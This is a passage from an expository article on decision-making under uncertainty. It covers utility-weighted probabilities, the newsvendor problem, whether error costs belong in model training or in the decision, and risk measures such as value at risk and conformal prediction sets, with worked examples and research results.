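where m(s) is the marginal utility of money in state s. Their purpose is to explain prices. An asset's price is its average payoff under these weights, discounted at the interest rate on safe loans. Stephen Ross in 1978, and Michael Harrison and David Kreps in 1979, proved the theorems that allow economists to use such weights without knowing anybody's utility function.

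Suppose bad years have a probability of 10% and an extra dollar is worth twice as much in a bad year as in a normal one. The weight of a bad year is then 0.1 × 2 / (0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1), or about 18%. If interest is zero, a contract that pays $1 in a bad year will sell for about 18 cents, although it pays only 10 cents on average. A buyer who knows the odds will still pay the extra 8 cents because the money arrives when she needs it most, which is also why people buy insurance.

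These weights don't depend on where zero is on the utility scale, because marginal utility is a difference between two utilities. They follow from comparing two actions. If a person is deciding whether to buy a small amount of an asset, then in each state the difference in utility between buying and not buying is roughly the net payoff times the marginal utility of money in that state.

Exponential tilting shifts probability toward bad outcomes:

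tilted p(y) ∝ p(y) · exp(−u(y)/θ)

The actuary Fredrik Esscher used a transformation of this form in 1932. According to QuantEcon's open economics lecture *Risk and Model Uncertainty*, David Jacobson and Peter Whittle developed the related theory of risk-sensitive choice in 1973 and 1981, and Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent later used it for decision makers who distrust their own model. The lecture describes such a decision maker as playing against an "evil alter ego" who picks the probabilities that hurt her most but incurs a penalty for moving them away from the forecast. θ sets the size of the penalty, so a lower θ means more distrust. In the example with losses of 0, 10 and 500, the disaster's weight is 1.6% when θ is 1,000 and 60% when θ is 100. Adding the same constant to every utility leaves these percentages unchanged, because it multiplies every weight by the same factor.

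When the forecast is a bell curve and utility is the payoff itself, tilting keeps the spread and lowers the mean by the variance divided by θ. QuantEcon's *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing* adds that the decision maker's overall valuation lies halfway between the original and tilted means, because it includes the penalty. The asset in the earlier example costs 100 and has an expected resale price of 106. If θ is 50 and the standard deviation is 5, the tilted mean is 105.5 and the valuation is 105.75, so the firm buys. If the standard deviation is 25 instead, the tilted mean is 93.5 and the valuation is 99.75, so the firm declines. A risk-neutral firm that trusted its forecast would buy in both cases, so tilting can lead a distrustful firm to refuse a purchase because of its spread alone. Conditional value at risk is a blunter reweighting that averages the payoff over the worst share of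 cases and ignores the rest.

### The newsvendor problem

The choices so far have been between two actions, but many businesses have to choose a quantity. The classic example is a newsvendor who must decide how many papers to stock before she knows how many people will want one. Francis Edgeworth studied a version in 1888 in which a bank decides how much cash to keep for withdrawals. Kenneth Arrow, Theodore Harris and Jacob Marschak gave the problem its modern form in 1951.

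Suppose she buys papers at 6, sells them at 10 and can't return the ones left over. Running out costs her 4 in lost profit for each missed sale, and each unsold paper costs her 6. To find the best order, compare stocking one more paper with not stocking it. The extra paper gains 4 if demand turns out to be high enough to sell it and loses 6 if not. She should keep adding papers until the two sides balance:

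4 · P(demand above the order) = 6 · P(demand at or below the order)

The best order is therefore the 40% quantile of demand, the quantity that demand has a 40% chance of not exceeding. In general, the right quantile is the profit on a sold paper divided by its selling price, here 4/10. This is another case of the half-weight rule, because at the best order the outcomes that favour ordering one more paper have the same weight (0.6 × 4 = 2.4) as the outcomes that count against it (0.4 × 6 = 2.4).

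If her demand forecast is a bell curve with a mean of 100, the 40% quantile is about 95 when the standard deviation is 20 and about 90 when it is 40. A larger error can lower or raise the best order, depending on the case. The table gives the best order and the expected cost of mismatch, which is how much less she earns on average than with perfect foresight.

| Cost of a paper | Best order, standard deviation 20 | Best order, standard deviation 40 | Cost of mismatch, standard deviation 20 | Cost of mismatch, standard deviation 40 |
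|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 95 | 90 | 77 | 155 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 160 |
| 1 | 126 | 151 | 35 | 70 |

When papers cost 6, the newsvendor should order fewer if her forecast is less accurate. When they cost 5, the forecast's error makes no difference to her order. When they cost 1, she should order more if the forecast is less accurate, in case demand is high, because missing a sale costs her nine times as much as having a paper left over. The rule "act only when the risk of error is low" doesn't help her, because she has to order some number, and a large error can justify a larger order as well as a smaller one.

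Halving the error halves the expected cost of mismatch in every row. Cutting the standard deviation from 40 to 20 is worth about 77 a day when papers cost 6 and about 35 when they cost 1.

The table also suggests when a point forecast is good enough. If the newsvendor ignores the unequal costs and orders the mean of 100, at a standard deviation of 20 she loses about 80 a day to mismatch, whatever the papers cost. That is less than 3 a day more than she would lose with the best order if papers cost 6, but more than double the 35 she would lose with the best order if they cost 1. Experiments have found that people do order too close to average demand, even when they know how demand is distributed.

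A newsvendor who can't get a full predictive distribution should therefore ask her forecaster for a particular quantile. A forecaster minimizes expected squared error by reporting the mean and expected absolute error by reporting the median. If the penalty is 4 points for each unit of demand above the forecast and 6 for each unit below it, the forecaster minimizes the expected penalty by reporting the 40% quantile. A quantile forecast is still a statement of belief. The truth of "Demand has a 40% chance of being 95 or less" doesn't depend on anyone's profit margin, and the newsvendor's costs only determine which quantile she needs. Calling 95 "expected demand" would be misleading, and a shop with a different margin might act on it.

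### Passing a forecast through the losses

When there are too many outcomes to list, a computer can apply the same approach to samples from a forecast. Lu, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Oriented Uncertainty Quantification for Risk Control in Earth System Spatiotemporal Foundation Models*, do this for AI models that forecast the weather and the oceans. Their system draws a set of possible futures from the forecast, calculates each action's loss in each future, and averages the losses for each action. A trained component then corrects these averages, which may be wrong because they come from a small set of samples from an imperfect model. Finally, the system adds a safety margin to each action's loss, based on how much it underestimated losses in past cases, and picks the action with the lowest total.

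The researchers compared methods on three tasks: warning of extreme rain, allocating resources in heatwaves and setting aside reserve power for renewable energy. They measured regret, which is the loss from the chosen action minus the loss from the action that was best in hindsight. Every method used the same forecasts.

| Method | Regret | Missed events | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the point forecast | 0.201 | 19.6% | 14.5% |
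| Average the losses over samples | 0.162 | 16.8% | 12.8% |
| Full method | 0.113 | 9.1% | 11.2% |

Since the forecasts didn't change, all of the improvement came from how the system used them. Averaging the losses over the samples, which is plain expected utility, cut regret by about a fifth. Adding the correction and the safety margin brought the total reduction to 44%. Increasing the number of samples from 5 to 20 lowered the full method's regret from 0.128 to 0.113, and using more than 20 reduced it only slightly further.

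In one case, a patch of the Pacific off Japan peaked at 2.3°C above normal. The average of the forecast samples reached only 1.6°C, but some samples crossed the threshold for a severe marine heatwave. The system estimated losses of 0.42 for issuing no advisory, 0.18 for extra monitoring and 0.20 for a severe advisory, so monitoring was narrowly the best option. Adding the safety margins raised the first two figures to 0.59 and 0.24 and left the third at 0.20, so the system chose the severe advisory. The margins make the rule more cautious than minimising expected loss, so the choice did not follow from utility weights alone. Lu and colleagues have not yet tried the system with the people who issue warnings and run power grids, whose actual losses may differ.

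### Is this wishful or fearful thinking?

A sceptic may object that hopes and fears have no bearing on what is true. The firm's disaster has a 1% chance of happening, so a manager who believed the chance was 85% would be paranoid. A gambler who overestimated the odds of a jackpot because it was large would be engaging in wishful thinking.

The objection is right about beliefs but does not apply to the weights, which are the relative sizes of the products of probability and utility. Calculating expected utility means multiplying each probability by its utility once, so anyone who treats a utility-weighted distribution as a forecast counts the utilities twice. If the manager took 15% and 85% as the probabilities of losing 10 and 500, he would calculate an expected loss of about 425 and would be willing to pay up to that much for protection worth 5.9.

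The weights also change with the action under consideration, which sensible beliefs about the world would not do. QuantEcon points out that tilted probabilities depend on the plan being evaluated. For the asset whose standard deviation is 25, a distrustful buyer worries about low prices and has a tilted mean of 93.5, while someone who has promised to deliver the asset later worries about high prices and has a tilted mean of 118.5. Both can start from the same forecast of 106. Lacoste-Julien and colleagues' weights would be even stranger as beliefs, because they favour the states in which the current action does well. Treating them as a forecast would be wishful thinking. In their power plant example, infinitely many bell curves lead to the right decision, so you can infer very little about the temperature from the one the operator happens to use.

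Forecasters should therefore report the probabilities unweighted, and the weights should be applied only when someone makes a decision. People with different stakes can then use the same forecast. They can also check whether the probabilities are calibrated, which they can't do with an 85% weight because it doesn't represent how often an event should occur.

Once a belief and a utility weighting have been combined, it can be impossible to separate them. QuantEcon's *Risk Aversion or Mistaken Beliefs?* shows that a risk-averse investor with correct beliefs and a risk-neutral investor with suitably pessimistic ones produce the same asset prices. In the example of the contract that pays out in a bad year, both would pay 18 cents, the first because she values the insurance and the second because he thinks a bad year has an 18% chance. To tell them apart, economists need more evidence, such as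 surveys of what investors expect, or more theory. A manager who sees only that a colleague refused a deal has the same difficulty. The colleague may have expected a low price, or may have expected a good price but disliked the risk, and the two call for different responses.

People seem to let the utility weights affect their probability estimates. Lieder and colleagues asked 100 people to estimate how many American adults had experienced each of 39 events in 2015, with a bonus for accuracy, and to rate how extreme each event was. After excluding 22 people who had failed attention checks, they found that the more extreme an event seemed, the more people tended to overestimate its frequency (a rank correlation of 0.46). Participants overestimated the frequency of murder by a factor of 159 and underestimated that of moving home by 52%. This fits the theory that extreme events come to mind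 too easily and that people don't fully correct for it, but it doesn't rule out other explanations, such as news coverage, which earlier researchers had also linked to overestimation. Whatever the cause, staff who have just been discussing a disaster may not be the best people to estimate its probability.

Keeping inference separate from decision-making is harder when nobody can calculate the true probabilities. *Variational Bayesian Decision-making for Continuous Utilities* (2019) notes that this separation is optimal only if the posterior is exact. With an approximation, it may be worth shaping the simplified belief around the decision, as the power plant operator did. *Post-hoc loss-calibration for Bayesian neural networks* (2021) goes further and corrects a model's predictions to favour high-utility decisions. A firm can reasonably use such predictions for the decision they were built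 for, but it should label them as corrected and keep the uncorrected probabilities for everything else.

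## Should the costs of error go into training or into the decision?

Training adjusts a model to minimise a score called the loss. A firm that especially wants to avoid one kind of error can use a loss that penalises that error more heavily, or it can train the model in the usual way and apply the costs of errors when it chooses an action. Both routes lead to the same decisions if the model's knowledge is fixed. But the choice of loss also affects what the model learns, so one route can work better than the other.

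### Two routes to one threshold

A firm that gains 10 on a good purchase and loses 30 on a bad one should buy only if it is more than 75% sure that the purchase is good. A model that predicts this probability is usually trained with log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually happened. If a purchase turns out well, the loss is 0.11 if the model gave that outcome a probability of 90%, and 2.30 if it gave 10%. The average loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the true one, so the firm can buy whenever the prediction is above 75%.

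Now suppose the firm triples the loss on bad purchases during training. A model that reports a score s then has an expected loss of

−q · ln(s) − 3 · (1 − q) · ln(1 − s)

which is lowest when

s = q / (q + 3 · (1 − q))

| True probability of a good purchase | Best score under the weighted loss |
|---|---|
| 50% | 25% |
| 60% | 33% |
| 75% | 50% |
| 90% | 75% |

The weighted score reaches 50% exactly when the probability reaches 75%, so a firm that buys whenever the score is above 50% makes the same purchases as before. Gans (2026) shows in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* that this holds for any two costs of error, as long as the training weights are in the same ratio as the costs.

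Like other utility-weighted figures, the score isn't a forecast. A firm that applied its 75% threshold to the score would reject every purchase with less than a 90% chance of being good.

### Testing the two routes

Engineers often put costs into the training loss, assuming that a model does best on the objective it was trained for. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on two image-recognition tasks and found that it failed in both.

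The first task was to diagnose chest X-rays. From a public set of 112,120 images, the researchers kept the 91,324 with a single label, which was either one disease or "no finding". They used 70% of these to train a 121-layer neural network and 20% to test it. They trained one version with errors on a chosen disease, such as pneumonia, counting 99 times as much as errors on any other class. They trained the other without weights and then applied the 99-to-1 ratio to its probabilities, using a formula like the one above. They trained each version five times and scored both on the weighted loss, which the first version had been trained to minimize. They also scaled the weights so that both versions would start from the same loss.

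The second task used a pre-trained transformer with 86 million parameters and two standard sets of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The researchers put the extra weight on the class that was hardest to recognise in each set, which was cats in CIFAR-10 and maple trees in CIFAR-100.

| Class with extra weight | Loss, weighted training | Loss, weights applied afterwards | Utility, weighted training | Utility, weights applied afterwards |
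|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Infiltration (cloudy lung tissue) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Cat | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Applying the weights afterwards gave a lower average loss in every row, by 7% for pneumonia and 27% for cats. In every row except infiltration, the worst run with this method beat the best run of weighted training. The utility columns score the final classifications, with a correct answer on the chosen class counting 99 times as much as any other. The gains in utility are smaller, and two of the diseases show none, because a better probability often leaves the classification unchanged. They are also less certain, since pneumonia makes up only about 0.3% of the training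 images (roughly 190 X-rays) and the test set probably contains only about 55 pneumonia cases.

The unweighted network needs the later adjustment. Without it, the network did worse on the weighted loss than the one trained with weights. The number of classes seems to matter too. In earlier work on X-rays with two classes, pneumonia or not, three of the same researchers found a statistically significant but small effect. A firm with a single yes-or-no question can therefore expect a smaller difference between the routes than the table shows.

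### Why might weighting make a model learn less?

Autor and colleagues distinguish two effects of a loss function: it determines what the model should output given what it has learned, and how much further learning reduces the loss. Weighting the loss by the costs of error makes the outputs right for what the model has learned, but it can reduce the benefit of learning more.

Suppose a model gives a group of patients a 50% chance of pneumonia. By making better use of the X-rays, it could divide the patients into two equal groups with chances of 20% and 80%. This would cut the average ordinary log loss by 0.193, from 0.693 to 0.500.

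With 99-to-1 weights, the best score for a patient with a 50% risk is already 99%. Dividing the group would change the scores only to 96.1% and 99.7%. If the weights are set to 1.98 and 0.02, so that they average one, dividing the group lowers the loss from 0.056 to 0.048, which is less than a twentieth of the reduction with equal weights.

The size of the gain matters because training changes a neural network's internal settings in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. If a distinction barely lowers the loss, training does little to make the network learn it. In the extreme case, if only pneumonia patients had any weight, the network could reach a perfect loss by reporting a 100% chance of pneumonia for everyone, without learning anything from the images.

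An argument for weighting the training loss is that it might direct learning to where it is useful. If missing a case is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for treatment is 1%. A doctor would then treat patients at 20% and 80% alike, so the model may not need to tell them apart. With the weights in the example, new information about patients below the threshold lowers the weighted loss by more than it lowers the ordinary one. A possible reply is that a network uses the same image features for all patients, so what it learns from the clearer cases also helps with the doubtful ones, but the experiments don't test this.

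A more ordinary statistical explanation is that weighting wastes data. With 99-to-1 weights, the 0.3% of images that show pneumonia have about 23% of the total weight, so chance features of roughly 190 X-rays can strongly affect the model. Autor and colleagues consider a similar explanation and reject it because, if it were right, the unweighted network should do better even without the adjustment, and it scores poorly. That result doesn't rule the explanation out, since unadjusted probabilities would do badly on the weighted loss however much the network had learned. The evidence that later adjustment works better is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular explanation.

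### When is it better to keep costs out of training?

Gans turns the argument into a general theorem. He assumes that data, computing time and model size are limited, so training balances the gain from more informative probabilities against the resources needed to learn them. If weighting reduces that gain, the trained model produces probabilities closer to the base rate.

Suppose half of the houses a firm could buy are good purchases, and that the firm gains 10 on a good house and loses 30 on a bad one. Ordinary training splits the houses into two equal groups, with 80% and 20% chances of being good. The firm buys the better group and earns an average of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 per house. If weighted training splits them into groups with 70% and 30% chances instead, buying the better group would lose an average of 2 per house, so the firm buys nothing. Moving the threshold doesn't help,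 because the model no longer separates out a group worth buying.

Gans proves that ordinary training is at least as good for every decision based on expected utility, whatever the costs, under three main conditions:

- Weighting reduces the gain from information at every probability.
- One of the two trained models is more informative than the other across the board, not just in some respects.
- The user applies the right threshold to the probabilities.

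The condition on the gain from information depends on the scale of the weights as well as their ratio. For the firm with a 3-to-1 ratio, weights of 1 and ⅓ reduce the gain at every probability, while weights of 3 and 1 increase it. Both pairs lead to the same best score, but larger weights make the loss matter more relative to the cost of learning. The theorem doesn't show that weighting always harms learning, so a firm would have to test the effect on its own model.

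The condition on users can fail because probabilities take effort to use. Gans cites a study of radiologists who often overrode confident AI predictions with less accurate judgments of their own, although they had been told that the AI's probabilities were well calibrated. In his model, a less informative tool can be better if it is easier to use. Suppose weighting lowers a user's payoff by 1 per case through worse decisions but spares her from processing two units of information. It is then worthwhile if the effort of processing each unit would lower her payoff by more than 0.5. But Gans also notes that a designer can often save the user's attention without making the model less informative, by training it normally and showing her a recommendation or a few risk categories. A firm that automates its purchases can program the threshold into its system.

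### The case for training on the decision

The case for bringing the decision into training is strongest when a model is too simple to fit everything. Such a model will make errors somewhere, preferably where they don't change the action. Decision-focused learning trains models with this aim.

Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, gives the example of a driver choosing between two routes. One always costs 1, and the cost of the other depends on travel conditions, represented by a single number x. The driver should switch routes at an x of about 1. The straight line that best fits the cost data puts the switch at 4, so the driver takes the wrong route whenever x is between 1 and 4. Another line fits the data much less well but leads to nearly optimal choices because it crosses a cost of 1 at about the right x.

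*Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (Elmachtoub and Grigas, 2017) measures a forecast's error by the regret it causes, which is the extra cost of the chosen action over the best one. This decision loss is zero for any forecast that leads to the best action, however inaccurate the forecast is. It is hard to train on because a small change in a forecast usually leaves the action, and therefore the loss, unchanged, which gives no direction for adjusting the model. The paper replaces the decision loss with a smoother upper bound, called SPO+, that provides this direction.

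They tested SPO+ on simulated journeys across a grid with 40 road segments. The cost of each segment depended on five features, through formulas that ranged from linear to an eighth-degree polynomial. They trained linear models on 100, 1,000 or 5,000 examples and ran 50 simulations for each setting. When the true formula was close to linear, ordinary least squares did about as well as SPO+, and slightly better if the costs were noisy. As the formula became more curved, SPO+ generally did better than least squares. A random forest, which averages many decision trees and can fit curves, did poorly with 100 examples but about matched SPO+ with 5,000. A more flexible model with enough data can therefore remove much of the advantage of training on the decision.

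Later theory supports this. Liu explains that if a model can represent the true relationship, ordinary training learns it faster, because the decision loss discards much of the information in each example. *A Solver-Free Training Method for Predict-then-Optimize* (2026) concludes from earlier proofs that decision-focused methods are mainly useful for models that can't represent the true relationship. *End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) describes the same pattern, with ordinary training performing better when the model has the right form and enough data.

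Some recent experiments are more favourable to decision-focused learning. In the simulations of *Online Decision-Focused Learning* (2025), where models learn continually from new cases, a decision-focused method beat both ordinary training and a version of Elmachtoub and Grigas's method, whether or not conditions changed over time. *DFF* (2025) points out that training on the decision loss from scratch may not settle on a solution and can produce predictions far from reality. It therefore starts with an ordinary model and then fine-tunes it for the decision.

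These findings are compatible with those of Autor and colleagues, who used large networks and a different kind of loss. A 99-to-1 weighting changes the penalty for errors at all probabilities, including errors that don't affect the action, while the decision loss counts only errors that do.

### Choosing a route

A firm with a flexible model and plenty of data should start with ordinary training and apply its costs afterwards. Decision-focused training makes more sense if the firm has to use a simple model, perhaps because it has few examples or needs a formula its staff can follow. Poor calibration near the threshold is a warning sign, because errors there can change the decision. For example, only 60% of the purchases that the model rates at about 75% might turn out well. The firm can then train the model both ways and compare the profits on cases that neither version has seen. It can also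 collect more data near the threshold, as Liu recommends, because data on clear cases will improve the fit without changing many decisions.

Ordinary training also makes it easier to respond when costs change. If a falling market raises the loss on a bad purchase from 30 to 90, the firm's threshold rises from 75% to 90%, and it can keep the same model. With the weighted model, the firm could raise the cutoff on the score from 50% to 75%, but the model would still have been trained with the old weights. A decision-focused model would usually need retraining, since its predictions may be reliable only around the old threshold. Such a model suits a firm that makes the same decision many times at stable costs, such as a delivery company choosing routes.

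The same problem arises when users have different costs of error, because a model built around a buyer's threshold of 75% may be badly wrong at a lender's threshold of 95%. Gans makes a similar argument about language models, which developers often train to give answers people prefer. He proves that such training helps if the preferences are stable and the training captures them correctly. If priorities vary between uses, strong training toward one set of preferences can do worse than keeping a wider range of answers and choosing among them once the user's priorities are known.

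## How much expected value is worth giving up for safety?

A firm with good probabilities and a correct list of costs may still not want to maximise its average payoff, because a high average can come with a chance of ruin. Suppose it must choose between deal A, which pays 100 with probability 90% and loses 200 otherwise, for an average of 70, and deal B, which pays 50 for certain. A firm that takes B gives up an average of 20 to avoid a 10% chance of losing 200. Whether this is a good trade depends on how the firm weighs the average against the spread of payoffs.

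### Four rules for one choice

One reason to take B is concave utility, which means that extra money is worth less to the firm the more it already has. Suppose the firm's utility is the logarithm of its total wealth. If it starts with 300, A is worth the same to it as a guaranteed 48.2, so it should take B. If it starts with 1,000, A is worth 65.5, so it should take A. If it starts with a million, A is worth 69.996, and the firm should act almost as if it were risk-neutral.

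Another rule is to subtract a multiple of the variance from the mean. A has a standard deviation of 90, so its variance is 8,100, and B's is zero. The firm should take B if the multiple is above 20/8,100, or about 0.0025. But this rule penalizes unusually high payoffs as well as low ones. Suppose a third deal pays 50 with probability 90% and 1,000 otherwise. It can't turn out worse than B, but at a multiple of 0.0025 it scores 145 − 203 = −58, so the firm would take B instead.

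Value at risk is the payoff that an action reaches or exceeds with a chosen probability. At the 5% level, that probability is 95%, and the value at risk for A is −200 because A pays 100 only 90% of the time. At the 15% level, the probability is 85%, and the value at risk for A is 100.

Conditional value at risk is the average payoff in the worst share of cases. A's worst 15% of cases are the 10% in which it loses 200 and another 5% in which it pays 100, so the average is (0.10 × −200 + 0.05 × 100) / 0.15 = −100.

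| Rule | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average payoff | 70 | 50 | A |
| Logarithmic utility, wealth of 300 (as a certain payoff) | 48.2 | 50 | B |
| Logarithmic utility, wealth of 1,000 (as a certain payoff) | 65.5 | 50 | A |
| Mean minus 0.001 × variance | 61.9 | 50 | A |
| Mean minus 0.005 × variance | 29.5 | 50 | B |
| Value at risk, 5% level | −200 | 50 | B |
| Value at risk, 15% level | 100 | 50 | A |
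| Conditional value at risk, worst 5% | −200 | 50 | B |
| Conditional value at risk, worst 15% | −100 | 50 | B |

Each rule has a setting for how cautious to be, which the mathematics doesn't determine. A firm using value at risk switches from B to A as soon as the level reaches 10%. With conditional value at risk, it chooses B until it is averaging over the worst 60% of cases.

### What value at risk hides

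At the 15% level, a firm using value at risk treats A as if it paid 100 for certain. It would do the same if the possible loss were 20,000 instead of 200, even though A would then lose 1,910 on average. Conditional value at risk would fall from −100 to −13,300.

Value at risk can also penalise diversification, as Farzaneh and Simeone (2026) point out in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Control*. Suppose the firm puts half its money into each of two independent copies of A. It then gets 100 with probability 81%, loses 50 with probability 18% and loses 200 with probability 1%. Its value at risk at the 15% level drops from 100 to −50, because the chance that at least one copy fails is 19%. Yet a loss of 200 is now only a tenth as likely, and conditional value at risk improves from −100 to −60.

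A firm that faces many such choices should apply its rule to the total rather than to each deal. If it takes 100 independent copies of A, it earns 7,000 on average, and the average total in the worst 15% of cases is about 5,550. A hundred copies of B earn 5,000. The rule that favours B for a single deal therefore favours A for a hundred, and a firm that judged the deals one at a time would give up 2,000 on average. This depends on the deals being independent.

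### Choosing the best worst case

To calculate value at risk directly, a firm needs a probability for every outcome, but a simpler summary, called a prediction set, can be enough. This is a set of outcomes built to contain the true one with a stated probability, called its coverage. For example, a doctor might have a prediction set with 95% coverage that contains two possible diagnoses for a patient, pneumonia and COVID-19.

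Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) prove in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* that prediction sets play the same role in maximising value at risk as calibrated probabilities play in maximising a risk-neutral agent's average payoff. Given a suitable prediction set, an agent who maximises value at risk can follow the max-min rule, which is to choose the action whose worst payoff within the set is highest.

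Simeone gives a short proof for a single case with known probabilities. Let α be the risk level, such as 5%.

1. Take any set with coverage of at least 1 − α, and let m be the worst payoff inside it of the action that the max-min rule selects. The truth lies in the set with probability at least 1 − α, and whenever it does, the action pays at least m. The action's value at risk is therefore at least m.
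2. Now take the action with the highest value at risk, v, and collect all the outcomes in which it pays at least v. By the definition of value at risk, these outcomes have a total probability of at least 1 − α, so they form a valid prediction set. The action's worst payoff inside this set is at least v, so the max-min rule also achieves at least v. It can't achieve more, since v is the highest value at risk available.

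In the choice between A and B, a set with 85% coverage can leave out A's failure. Inside that set, A pays 100 and B pays 50, so the firm should take A. A set with 95% coverage has to include the failure, so the worst payoffs are −200 for A and 50 for B, and the firm should take B.

The set in the second step depends on the agent's payoffs. A set built for another purpose, such as being as small as possible, still has a guarantee but may lead to a worse action.

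### Risk-Averse Calibration

Kiyani and colleagues turn the theory into a method called Risk-Averse Calibration. They tested it on chest X-rays, using these utilities, which they drew up with the help of an AI:

| True condition | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | Additional testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Pneumonia | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
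| Lung opacity | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

In an invented example, a patient's X-ray is 85% likely to be normal, 10% likely to show COVID-19, 3% likely to show pneumonia and 2% likely to show lung opacity. Doing nothing has an expected utility of 8.5 and testing has 4.6, so a risk-neutral doctor should do nothing. At the 5% level, the value at risk is 0 for doing nothing and 4 for testing, so a doctor who chooses the action with the higher value at risk should test.

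It is impossible to guarantee 95% coverage for every individual patient from a limited amount of data without further assumptions. The method therefore guarantees it on average over patients and gives some of them more coverage than others. It works as follows:

1. A trained model gives probabilities for each case.
2. For each possible level of coverage, the method finds the highest payoff that some action reaches with that probability. For the invented patient, this is 10 (by doing nothing) up to 85% coverage, and 4 (by testing) above that.
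3. The method sets a price β on coverage, the same for every case, and gives each case the coverage that maximises payoff + β × coverage. The invented patient gets 85% coverage and no action if β is below 40, and full coverage and a test if it is above 40. For a patient who is 97% likely to be normal, the switch comes at 200.
4. The prediction set contains every outcome in which the chosen action pays at least the payoff from the second step.
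5. The method looks for the lowest β at which the sets contain the truth often enough in cases held back from training. It counts the new case among them, trying each possible diagnosis in turn.
6. The doctor applies the max-min rule to the resulting set. The worst payoff inside it is a certificate, a level that the actual payoff will reach with probability at least 1 − α, averaged over patients.

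The method weighs errors against utility at the same rate in every case, so it accepts errors where they add the most utility. At a β of 100, it tests the first patient and sends the second one home. A poor model leads to low certificates, but the guarantee holds however poor the model is, provided that the new case comes from the same source as the held-back cases.

The medical experiment used a public database of X-rays, with 70% for training, 10% for calibration and 20% for testing. The comparison policy calibrated the same model's probabilities and maximised expected utility. It chose no action for more than 60% of patients with COVID-19. Risk-Averse Calibration cut that share to below 10% at an α of 2% and lowered average utility by less than 5%.

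The second experiment used film ratings from the MovieLens dataset. The utility of recommending a film was its rating minus 3, so it ranged from −2 for a one-star film to 2 for a five-star film. Not recommending a film had a utility of 0. At an α of 5%, Risk-Averse Calibration cut recommendations of films rated 1 or 2 by 75%, and average utility fell by 15%. In both experiments, Risk-Averse Calibration also had higher average utility than three other methods that applied the max-min rule to standard prediction sets.

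The medical result depends heavily on the utilities. In the table, sending a COVID-19 patient home is only 10 points below the best treatment, the same as the gap between sending a healthy patient home and zero. If missing COVID-19 is a critical error, the utility of that outcome should perhaps be much lower. At −40, the risk-neutral doctor would also test the invented patient. Better utilities may therefore remove some of the apparent need for risk aversion.

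### Outcomes outside the set

The max-min rule inherits the blind spot of value at risk, since it ignores whatever lies outside the set. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, therefore return to expected loss. They assume that the decision maker knows only the set and its coverage, and they calculate the highest expected loss that any probabilities consistent with the coverage could produce:

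worst loss inside + α · max(worst loss outside − worst loss inside, 0)

The decision maker then chooses the action for which this figure is lowest. In terms of payoffs, if α is 15% and A's failure is outside the set, A scores 100 − 0.15 × 300 = 55 and B scores 50, so the firm should take A. If A could lose 300 instead of 200, it would score 40 and the firm should take B, though A would still pay 60 on average. The rule is more cautious than expected value because it allows for a 15% chance of failure when the true chance is 10%. In tests on medical diagnosis and other safety-critical tasks, Wang and Dobriban's method made fewer critical mistakes than the max-min rule, especially when outcomes outside the set were costly. *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) adapts the rule to decisions made one after another, with sets that grow or shrink as outcomes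 come in.

Farzaneh and Simeone use conditional value at risk instead. They work from a formula that, in terms of payoffs, is

conditional value at risk = max over t of { t − E[max(t − payoff, 0)] / α }

Here t is a reserve level, and the expectation is the average shortfall below it. For A at the 15% level, the best t is 100, and the formula gives 100 − 30/0.15 = −100. Once t is fixed, the decision maker takes the action with the smallest expected shortfall in each case. This rule is based on the average outcome outside the set, while the max-min rule is based on the worst outcome inside it.

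Both rules were tested in simulations of a base station aiming a radio beam at a phone. In one simulation, the estimated direction was off by 3 degrees to one side or the other. At an α of 30%, the value-at-risk rule aimed near the middle until one side was 70% likely, then switched abruptly to that side and ignored the less likely one. The other rule shifted its aim gradually as the probability changed.

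In a second simulation, which used a model of Munich, the target was to keep the average loss in the worst 20% of cases below 0.25. The value-at-risk method missed this target in 53.4% of 500 trials, while the other method never missed it. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the value-at-risk method wasn't designed for that target, but it does show that a guarantee about how often large losses occur may not limit their size.

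A firm that adopts conditional value at risk should use it to make decisions, not to produce forecasts that it reads as probabilities. In *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) give the example of an event with a true probability of 80%. Expected log loss is lowest when the forecast is 80%, but if only the part of the loss above 0.5 counts, as it might under conditional value at risk, the best forecast is about 61%. They also warn that conditional value at risk relies on the probabilities of rare outcomes, which models estimate least reliably, so they combine it with sets of plausible probabilities.

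### A guarantee for each action

A guarantee that holds on average can still fail often for a particular action. Suppose a hospital has a 95% guarantee that payoffs will reach their certificates. It gives a safe treatment to 90% of patients, and the certificate always holds. It operates on the other 10%, and the certificate fails half the time. The overall failure rate is 5%, as promised, but the rate for surgery is 50%, which a patient would want to know before having an operation.

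Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, require the certificate to hold with probability 1 − α among the cases that receive each action. Their method uses a separate coverage parameter for each action instead of a single β. These parameters are hard to set because changing one also changes which cases receive which action. Zhu and colleagues prove that their sets always lead to a policy with the required guarantee, but the method may not find the best such policy. For example, the best policy might use a specialised treatment only for a few easy cases. The method might use a safe default for some of these because it has to certify every case that its own sets direct to the treatment.

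They repeated the X-ray experiment with an α of 5%:

| Method | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | Additional testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
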